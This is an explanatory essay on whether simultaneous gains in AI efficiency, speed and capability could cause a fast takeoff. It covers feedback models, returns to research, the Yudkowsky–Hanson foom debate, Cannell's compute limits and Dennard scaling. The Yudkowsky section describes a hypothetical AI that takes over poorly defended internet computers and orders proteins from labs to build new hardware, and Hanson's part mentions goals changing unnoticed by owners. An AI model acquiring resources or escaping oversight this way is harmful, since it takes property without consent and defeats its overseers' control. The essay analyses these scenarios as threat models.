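# Could Simultaneous Gains in AI Efficiency, Speed and Capability Cause a Takeoff? Scenarios, Models and Historical Comparisons

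## What it means for efficiency, speed and capability to rise together

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length run from days (a "fast" takeoff) to decades (a "slow" one). One argument for a fast takeoff is that algorithms, the chips they run on, and the range of tasks AI can do would all improve at the same time, and each gain would help to bring about the others.

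The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

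Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the process should repeat. A machine more intelligent than any human is also better at designing machines, so it can design one beyond the best that humans can design. Because humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds the conditions that intelligence must be comparable between systems and that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, intervenes.

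Even if both conditions are met, Good's reasoning implies only a sequence of better machines, without establishing how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the first successor gains 10 points in ability, the next 5 and the next 2.5, the improvements never end, but their total never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that the explosion may not come if ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of something the machines cannot supply. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which ability becomes infinite in finite time. The more common and looser meaning, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI contributing to AI research, is more useful here.

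### Four kinds of improvement

Algorithmic efficiency improves when the same result takes less computation. For example, someone looking for a surname in a thousand-page telephone directory can open it in the middle, rule out the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about ten openings, rather than turning the pages one at a time. In AI, efficiency figures need to specify whether the saving is in training a model, the process that forms it from data, or in running it afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this kind of progress both as less training computation for a fixed level of ability and as more ability for a fixed amount of training computation.

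Hardware efficiency is computation per joule or per dollar. An LED bulb gives the same light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, but the cost of an hour of light also depends on the price of the bulb. Similarly, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) notes that computation per dollar rises both when chips use less energy and when they become cheaper to make.

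Serial speed is how quickly one AI system completes a chain of steps, regardless of how many copies run in parallel. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite the old saying that nine women cannot make a baby in a month. In their scenario, AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The extra copies help with work that can be divided, but only the extra speed helps when each step needs the result of the one before. Speed alone might not be enough either. Irving John Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

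However, running more copies of a model and running each copy faster both use the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computation a model needs, its owner can run twice as many copies or, where the hardware allows it, the same number at twice the speed, but not both.

Capability is the range of tasks an AI can do at all, regardless of expense. Making a pocket calculator a thousand times cheaper would not enable it to translate a letter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measures capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of computation on the tasks it already performs.

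Capability can rise with almost no gain in efficiency. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models of different sizes from one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The larger models solved harder problems, with diminishing gains, but they generated almost as much text per correct answer as the smaller ones. The evidence is narrow, since it covers one model family and puzzle-like problems, but it is enough to show that this can happen.

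Developers can often turn a gain in efficiency into a gain in capability, or the reverse. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two examples from OpenAI. The company used better software mostly to make an existing model cheaper and faster when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and to make a more capable model when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Developers can use a saving in training computation for either purpose, but they can't use all of it for both. Adding the gains in efficiency to the gains in capability may therefore count some of them twice.

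### Multiplying, and waiting for the slowest

Suppose that three things triple every year for unrelated reasons: a company's computing budget, the amount of computation each dollar buys, and the number of tasks the company's software completes per unit of computation. The total number of tasks the company completes is the product of the three, so it grows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold a year.

A quantity that multiplies by g each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months. A single factor that triples each year therefore doubles about every 7.6 months, and the product of all three doubles about every 2.5 months. The company completes 729 times as many tasks after two years as it did at the start, and nearly 20,000 times as many after three. This growth is exponential and very fast, but the doubling time stays the same, so growth does not accelerate if acceleration means that each doubling takes less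 time than the last.

If only one factor had been growing and the other two then began growing too, the doubling time would fall from 7.6 months to 2.5 and stay there. Someone reading a historical record that covered only the transition could mistake this one-time change for the start of an ongoing acceleration.

Factors multiply only when more of one is useful without more of the others. A bicycle factory might start with matching supplies of parts, then in a year get ten times as many frames, three times as many wheels and 1.2 times as many brakes. Multiplying these gains gives 36, but the factory can make only about 1.2 times as many bicycles, and the extra frames and wheels go unused. Economists call such inputs complements. None can readily replace another, so the scarcest one limits output.

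Most real inputs lie somewhere between these extremes. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when one input cannot replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Below one the inputs count as complements, above one as substitutes. For research that uses computation K and labour L with equal weight, the standard formula is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

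If K stays fixed and L grows a thousandfold, research output rises about 266-fold when σ = 2 and about 32-fold when σ = 1, where the formula reduces to √(KL). When σ = 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more labour can never raise it beyond double.

It is not known which of these describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and computation from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which made the two look like strong substitutes. They then counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computation. Those experiments had become more expensive as models grew, and the estimate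 was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

The data are too limited to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that research computation was always a third of training computation. This means treating the number of large experiments a company could run as constant, which weakens the second estimate in particular.

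### Feedback and the returns to research

The calculations so far leave out feedback, in which one year's output changes the next year's growth. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become inputs tomorrow, and they observe that most technologies arguably have one. Predicting an acceleration therefore requires knowing how strong the loop is, not just that it exists.

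Forethought illustrates this with a simplified example. The stock of chips is fixed, and one AI system does all the research, writing one paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half. Progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. If the required number of papers instead grows from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

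The quantity that separates the two is the returns to research, r: the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. *Cumulative* means all the work ever done on the problem, so that 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, the length of each doubling follows in three steps:

1. If efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
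2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are now at work, so the time needed is 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times the previous doubling time.

Starting from a doubling time of 12 months, this gives:

| r | Successive doubling times, in months | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
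| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

At r = 1, the feedback exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research, and growth is exponential. At r = 0.5, growth is linear, with efficiency rising by the same amount every year. At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is physically impossible. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below one as a technology nears its limits, so accelerating growth is only the early part of an S-shaped curve. The time it takes to build each new AI system also limits the speed of growth.

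A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration that lasts even if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Whether it is possible depends heavily on r, and published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

The table leaves out duplicated effort. In Davidson and Houlden's general rule, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p falls below one when researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. With r = 2 and p = 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months. Duplication makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual, but the dividing line between them stays at r = 1.

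Some authors define r differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), r is the power to which the level of technology is raised in the equation for its rate of growth. Without duplication, that power equals 2 − 1/r, using the table's r, which gives 1.5, 1 and 0 for the three rows. Under both definitions, growth is exponential when r = 1.

Ord also points out that when efficiency is the quantity that grows in such models, the result is an "efficiency explosion", with ever more AI workers but none of them more capable. Forethought tries to account for capability by counting any improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would. This makes the calculation possible, but it is hard to determine how many doublings a new capability is worth.

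The assumption that r stays constant over long periods is also open to doubt. Forethought supports it with experience curves, which show the cost of products such as transistors and solar panels falling steadily with each doubling of the total number made. The pattern has held for decades in those two cases. But experience curves track production, while r concerns research, so the evidence is indirect. Forethought also concedes that the whole relationship may be an artefact.

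Human population is an older example of accelerating growth. Davidson and colleagues start from about 200 million people at the beginning of the common era. The first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing the population to 6.4 billion in 2000. Davidson and colleagues explain that with more people, there were more workers to farm and more people to improve farming methods, so doubling the population more than doubled food production.

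Growth can also be very fast without accelerating. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Although progress slows from the outset, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which could reasonably be called a fast takeoff.

### Why gains arrive together

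Several measures of a technology may rise in the same years for three different reasons.

One reason efficiency, speed and capability might rise together is chance. Separate lines of work, with separate people and budgets, can mature at about the same time. Their gains multiply if the factors are independent, as in the example of the 27-fold company, but the lines of work aren't linked, so one can stop while the others continue.

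Efficiency, speed and capability can also rise together because of a common cause. Forethought gives the example of researchers finding a way to make a language model three times smaller with no loss of performance. Running the model then takes a third of the computation. Training it takes about a ninth, because it needs a third as much data and a third of the computation for each piece of data. A growing supply of chips can also produce several gains at once, on a larger scale, by letting researchers build bigger, more capable models and test more new algorithms. When a common cause runs out, all the gains that depend on it falter, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computation.

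The remaining reason is feedback, in which one gain helps produce the next. For example, more efficient AI does more research, which makes AI more efficient. Similarly, a cheaper product sells more widely, and the sales pay for further improvements.

Efficiency, speed and capability could rise together by chance, because of a common cause, or through feedback, in which gains in one lead to gains in the others. Halting one gain and leaving everything else alone would slow the others only if there were feedback between them. If the gains coincided by chance, or had a common cause that was still at work, the others would continue as before. History rarely offers such a clean test, but sometimes one improvement has stalled while others continued.

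The reason the gains coincide does not by itself determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Feedback with r below one gives growth that slows down. A common cause can make growth accelerate without feedback if the cause speeds up, as when investors put in money at an increasing rate. For transistors, chess programs, steam engines and DNA sequencing, as for AI, we therefore need to find out both whether chance, a common cause or feedback brought the gains together and whether growth accelerated or was only fast.

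## Yudkowsky's foom scenario and the engineering case against it

"Foom" is an informal word for a takeoff that lasts hours to weeks, driven by an AI improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for it. His scenario depends on feedback, with the AI using each gain in software, speed or hardware to obtain the next.

### From rewritten software to new hardware

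*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario in which an AI at a company, university or government begins a series of self-improvements that does not level off. Researchers might have found a way for the AI to redesign its own algorithms, or someone might have run existing algorithms on far more computing power than before. Yudkowsky does not commit to how long the AI would take to reach superintelligence, which could be anywhere from seconds to years.

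The AI starts by improving its own software. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received is y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth, dy/dt = my. People improve their tools and knowledge, but with much the same brains as their ancestors. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the intelligence that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expects such a loop either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because growth at a pace humans could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

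The bond equation does not support such a sharp division. If m is 2 per cent a year, y doubles in 35 years, and if m is 200 per cent, it doubles in about four months. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a slow case in which 80 years of human research produce an AI that is as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers together. In its first year, the AI adds one year's worth of research to those 80, a gain of 1.25 per cent, and at that rate its software takes more than 50 years to double. The calculation makes the unlikely assumption that nobody gives the AI more or faster hardware, but it shows that an AI with human-level research ability can improve itself only slowly.

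Yudkowsky's scenario includes faster thinking and more hardware. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles in that time. Anything a person does within a second, such as recognising a face, can therefore involve only about 100 sequential steps, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel. *Hard Takeoff* suggests that a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster of computers could think much faster than a human, even with less total computing power. By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected raw hardware speed to matter much and put more weight on better algorithms.

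*Hard Takeoff* illustrates the effect of extra hardware with an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make its planned improvements. The AI takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents machines legally, and ends up with 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the planned improvements take five years instead of 50. Every later improvement to its code also runs on all the new machines.

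The speed of such a loop depends on both the gain per round and the time each round takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough to give the same average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite code and use existing computers rather than wait for a new chip factory. An AI that improves by 0.1 per cent an hour improves more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that makes a single hundredfold gain at the end of the year.

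The AI in Yudkowsky's example acquires new hardware last. It learns to predict how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which do so within 72 hours. It uses these proteins to build molecular machines, which then build much faster processors. Yudkowsky suggested that such nanotechnology might follow very soon after protein structure prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but no molecular factories have followed. This does not refute the scenario, because AlphaFold cannot plan a new industry as Yudkowsky's AI would, but it does show that prediction alone was a smaller part of the problem than the example implies.

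### What evolution suggests about the returns

The scenario requires each round of improvement to produce enough gain to drive the next. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it would is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If better mental algorithms had left little use for extra brain tissue, evolution could have produced the same intelligence with a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional size more valuable. He concedes that very little can be inferred from this about how large the returns were, but it is evidence against the view that each step up in intelligence needs ten times as much hardware as the last.

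The fossil record also shows no obvious slowdown. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step to *Homo sapiens* took another 1.8 million. However, nobody can measure whether these steps were equally large. Competition between early humans probably came to depend more on intelligence, in which case natural selection for it was stronger during the second step. Yudkowsky accepts this and claims only that returns did not fall sharply.

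On speed, Yudkowsky argues that discoveries often have to be made in order. Nobody could have invented the jet aeroplane before the engine, and hiring twice as many researchers does not let Intel produce new chips twice as fast. Someone who thought faster could make the discoveries sooner, unless equipment held them up. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for the telescope. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' thinking limits them more than their instruments do.

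Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game as evidence that people gain little from working in larger numbers. Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet, with about 5,000 of them voting on a typical move, and won after 62 moves. The voters had roughly 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov, but they could share their thoughts only in words. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to gain more from numbers because they could copy skills directly from one to another. A footnote acknowledges that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. Yudkowsky also judges that science has gained little from its growing workforce. If that is because discoveries have to come in order, extra copies of an AI would not help much either.

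### Hanson: many parts and many firms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated these arguments with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in 2011. MIRI collected the exchange in a 2013 e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson accepts that machines may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that economic growth may then speed up enormously, but he doubts there will be a "local" explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a version of this scenario in which one AI and a small team start with a tiny share of the world's resources and pull ahead through one big innovation in software architecture.

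Hanson thinks intelligence has too many parts for Yudkowsky's foom scenario. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he describes the brain as a large collection of different modules, several of which may contribute to a single task. Systems like this, including economies and large computer programs, usually improve through many small changes, and improving any one part does little for the whole.

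Programmers know the arithmetic behind this as Amdahl's law. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the working day looking through code. A tool that did this instantly would make them only about 5 per cent faster. Even if 19 of 20 equal parts become a thousand times as fast, the whole becomes less than 20 times as fast if the last part stays the same. A foom that depends on many different parts therefore needs nearly all of them to improve at once.

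Hanson also expects innovations to spread. A firm with a better product gains on its competitors, but they copy it, buy it or develop something that complements it, and the innovation seldom helps the firm in unrelated industries. Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) therefore puts the probability of the full foom scenario at "much less than one percent". The scenario requires a technical advance that is unusually large, improves performance at a wide range of tasks, and stays secret within one project, and each of these properties is rare. It also requires more than speed, such as the AI's goals changing radically without its owners noticing, so the estimate is not the probability of fast growth alone.

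Yudkowsky replies that the other apes could not copy early humans, who pulled ahead partly because their genetic improvements never reached chimpanzees. China, in contrast, could grow faster than Australia because it could import existing knowledge. AI projects would resemble separate species if their systems were too different to exchange improvements, or if they kept their research secret. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely but acknowledges that open-source chess programs improved faster by sharing ideas. If the returns to self-improvement were large enough, a lead of a few days might be enough even if projects shared improvements.

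The success of large language models counts against part of Hanson's argument. One general training method has produced systems that translate, write software and answer questions about medicine, without a separately designed module for each task. Open Philanthropy had already suggested in 2016 that a few insights might produce an AI that learns its many abilities on its own. But the success of these models does not show that one company could keep such a method to itself.

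### Cannell's formula

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics programming and deep learning, also rejects foom, but for almost the opposite reason to Hanson. Cannell regards intelligence as the product of one fairly simple kind of learning, which evolution and computer scientists both found. What makes it expensive is the amount of computation it needs. In 2023 Cannell summarised the limits on an AI's intelligence, I, as

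I = min( I/flop × flop/J × J , I/flop × flop/$ × $ )

A flop is one arithmetic operation, J is energy in joules, $ is money and I is intelligence, by which Cannell means an agent's power to influence the future through its choices. I/flop measures software efficiency, while flop/J and flop/$ measure hardware efficiency. The "min" means the smaller of the two products applies. If a project has enough energy for 10^26 operations but enough money for only 10^25, saving energy does not help unless it also saves money. Better software helps whichever limit applies, because I/flop appears in both products.

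Gains in the factors of each product multiply, as they did for the company whose output grew 27-fold a year. Cannell objects that foom needs some combination of these factors to improve by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) within days or weeks, and that there is no known way to achieve this.

Hardware cannot improve that quickly by ordinary means, since a new generation of chips takes months or years to design and manufacture. Taking over existing machines is faster, but it offers less than Yudkowsky's example implies. The AI in *Hard Takeoff* starts on a thousand processors, which leaves many more for it to take, but Cannell expects the first human-level AI to need one of the world's largest supercomputers for training alone. If it already uses 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, taking all the others would increase its computing power by at most a factor of 100.

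Cannell also doubts that much can be gained from serial speed. A chip with 100 billion transistors that carries out one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. Successful AI systems run on GPUs, which carry out many thousands of operations at once. Molecular factories would bypass the chip industry, but Cannell argues that living cells already operate close to the physical limits for such machines. Computers made from something like cells would save energy but learn slowly.

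Critics of Cannell replied that an AI would need only one of these routes. An AI that found much better software would not need new chips, and one that could design much better chips might manage with its existing software. The formula allows for this, since a large enough rise in software efficiency would be enough on its own. But having several routes helps less if they share an obstacle, and most of these require the AI to train a successor.

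### How quickly could an AI retrain itself?

Cannell's most concrete argument puts a limit on the time each round takes. An AI that designs a better learning algorithm still has to train a new system with it. From the size and speed of the human brain and about 30 years of learning, Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. Nvidia's sales suggested that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs in 2023, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an AI that controlled all of them could perform

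10^6 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 10^26 operations a day.

Cannell then assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much training as the one before. If human level takes 10^26 operations, the next level takes 10^27, which is more than the world's GPUs could perform in a week. If human level takes 10^24, the next two levels are complete within the first day and a half, and a third by about day 13.

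The world now has many more chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated that the total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia chips that each roughly match Cannell's 10^15 operations a second. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that the capacity sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is close to 40 million at the end of 2026.

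| Operations in the training run | With 1 million GPUs | With the equivalent of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.8 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^26 | 28 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^27 | 12 days | 7 hours |
| 10^28 | 116 days | 3 days |
| 10^29 | 3.2 years | 29 days |

An AI that took 10^26 operations to train could now go through two further levels in a little over three days, while in 2023 it could not have completed one in a week. The bound alone therefore no longer rules out a foom of a few weeks. However, having 40 times as many chips adds fewer than two levels, because each level needs ten times as much computation as the last. The gain would also disappear if the first AI able to do research without human help took 10^28 operations to train, because its first successor would then take 10^29, or about a month on all the AI chips in the world.

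No AI is likely to control all of them. Cannell estimates that without an efficient way to spread training across many sites, the usable total would be 10 to 100 times smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest site in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. At about a kilowatt for every 10^15 operations a second, it has roughly the computing power that Cannell attributed to the whole world in 2023. So the first column of times in the table now describes what a single company might do with its own machines.

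The table holds software efficiency constant. If each generation found a way to train its successor with a tenth of the computation, every level would take as long as the one before. Some improvements also don't require training a new model from scratch, since developers can train an existing model further or give it better tools. The bound therefore doesn't settle how much software alone could speed up the process.

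The limit Cannell calculated is also much less restrictive over a year than over a week. With a million GPUs, an AI that began at 10^26 operations could complete two further levels in about four months. With 40 million, it could complete four in under 11 months. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected AI to improve itself about a hundredfold in six to twelve months through software, with each generation taking a few months. Cannell's calculation does little to rule that out, though Cannell had defined foom as taking days or hours.

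### Is the brain already close to the best design?

The case against large gains in software and chips depends on how much room for improvement remains. Engineers call a design Pareto-optimal when they cannot improve any of its important properties without making another worse, and the set of all such designs is the Pareto frontier. In a young field, designs are far from the frontier and can become faster, cheaper and smaller together. As the field matures, engineers more often have to worsen one property to improve another. Cannell gives the example of video games, where programmers found the best uses of each new console within a few years. Even a very clever programmer is unlikely to make a modern 3D game run on a 1970s Atari.

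Cannell argues that the brain is near such a frontier. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that it performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A millionth of that would be 10^-19 joules, only about 30 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a single bit at body temperature. Each operation involves reading a stored value, multiplying by it and updating it with some reliability, so Cannell considers 10^-19 joules too little for any conventional computer. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but engineers are far from building a practical one.

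Even if this is right, it limits only intelligence per joule. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on food, but a data centre can use a power station. Cannell replies that if one human equivalent needs ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts, matching ten billion people would take 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, about five times as much power as humanity uses from all sources.

But an AI could speed up AI research without matching all of humanity. Yudkowsky points out that most people are not scientists, most scientists don't work on AI, and all of them sleep. The 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would support about 95,000 human equivalents working around the clock at Cannell's 10 kilowatts each. That may be comparable to the number of people who work on advancing AI. On Cannell's figures, a sudden leap to the power of a whole civilisation therefore looks implausible, but AI could take over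 a large share of AI research at a single site.

Critics also asked how humans had become so much more capable than other apes if brains were already near the frontier. Human brains are structured much like those of other primates, so a modest change in design seems to have had enormous effects. Cannell replies that the decisive change was language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and that this can happen only once. Yudkowsky considers the same argument but doubts that humans have completed the transition. People still teach each other slowly, in words, and much of what an expert knows is lost when they die, whereas AI systems can copy everything they have learned. The evidence from apes is a single case and fits both accounts, but the two accounts imply very different things about what better communication between AI systems would achieve.

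Cannell thinks that software can still improve by perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but that a sudden gain of many is unlikely because evolution and human researchers have arrived at similar methods. The recent record fits this fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so there was a lot of room for improvement, but the gain took seven years. At that rate, a millionfold gain would take about 15 years. Achieving it in two weeks would require progress nearly 400 times as fast, even if improvements did not get harder to find.

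### Hard problems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another objection is that much better algorithms may not exist for some problems. If each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computation as the last, an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back, a scenario Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle."

The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example. It is one of the NP-hard problems, for which nobody has found an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, and a proof of this would settle whether P equals NP. If they are right, an AI could spend the equivalent of thousands of years on these problems and end up with only a proof that no fast general method is possible.

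Defenders of foom reply that an AI needs to get better only at enough of the useful problems, not at all problems. It rarely needs a perfect answer to the hardest possible case. For example, a delivery company does well with a route that is 1 per cent too long. Small advantages can also have large effects, as when a slightly better forecast of share prices earns a fortune. These replies are reasonable, but they do not show how quickly an AI could find the improvements that remain.

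In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the assumptions behind the objection. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to check. Cleverer methods take fewer steps, but the hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so the time would keep doubling with every few variables added. OpenAI's AI produced a refutation, and Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

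The refutation weakens the complexity objection in two ways. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. An AI also found a better algorithm after decades of failed attempts, so such failures are weaker evidence than they seemed that no better algorithm exists.

But the result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how running time grows as problems become extremely large. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps to solve a problem with n variables. That is far fewer than 2^n, but with 1,000 variables it is still about 1.6 × 10^30 steps, which would take roughly 50,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. If the exponent were 100 times larger, the algorithm would be slower than checking every combination until n exceeded 2^100, which is more variables than any computer could store.

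P versus NP also remains open, so 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem may still have no algorithm that is fast in every case. The refutation doesn't make AI cheaper to train either. Developers mostly gain from cutting the computation for a training run by a factor of two or ten, and theorems about growth rates don't show whether such savings are possible. The 700-fold fall since 2019 happened while most computer scientists still believed the hypothesis.

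## Transistor scaling from 1974 to the mid-2000s

Several properties of computer chips improved together by orders of magnitude, as Cannell said foom would require, but over decades rather than weeks. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As transistors multiplied, they also became faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained this pattern, now called Dennard scaling, in a 1974 paper.

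### One change, several gains

Dennard (1981) recalled that the work began in 1970, when IBM formed a small group to take advantage of expected advances in lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The group worked out how to shrink a transistor and how well the smaller version would perform.

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one part, the gate, allows current to flow through a channel in the silicon below, and a thin layer of insulation separates the two. Dennard's rule is to divide the length, the width, the thickness of the insulation and the voltage by the same number, k. The other changes follow:

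1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same and electrons move through the channel at the same speed as before.
2. The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation. It falls by k² / k = k. The voltage also falls by k, so the charge needed to switch the transistor falls by k².
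3. The current is the charge per unit of channel length times the speed of the electrons. The charge falls by k² and the length by k, so the current falls by k.
4. The delay is the time the current takes to deliver the charge. It falls by k² / k = k.
5. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k². The area of the transistor also falls by k², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

With k = 1.4, each transistor takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Each is 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power, so the whole chip uses the same power. The chip can perform 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as many switching operations a second, and each operation takes a little over a third of the energy. After five such steps, a chip of the same size has 32 times as many transistors, each more than five times as fast, and uses no more power.

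These gains multiply like those of the company whose output grew 27-fold a year, but they all came from shrinking the transistor and its voltage. The industry therefore did not need separate breakthroughs in density, speed and energy, though it did need a long series of advances in lithography and materials to keep shrinking transistors. According to *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007), the scaling rules became the industry's roadmap. New generations of chips appeared about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later every two.

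### What chipmakers did with the gains

Real chips did not follow the scaling rules exactly. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. Meanwhile, the smallest features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Manufacturers could keep the voltage fixed because they saved enough power by switching to CMOS, a more efficient type of circuit.

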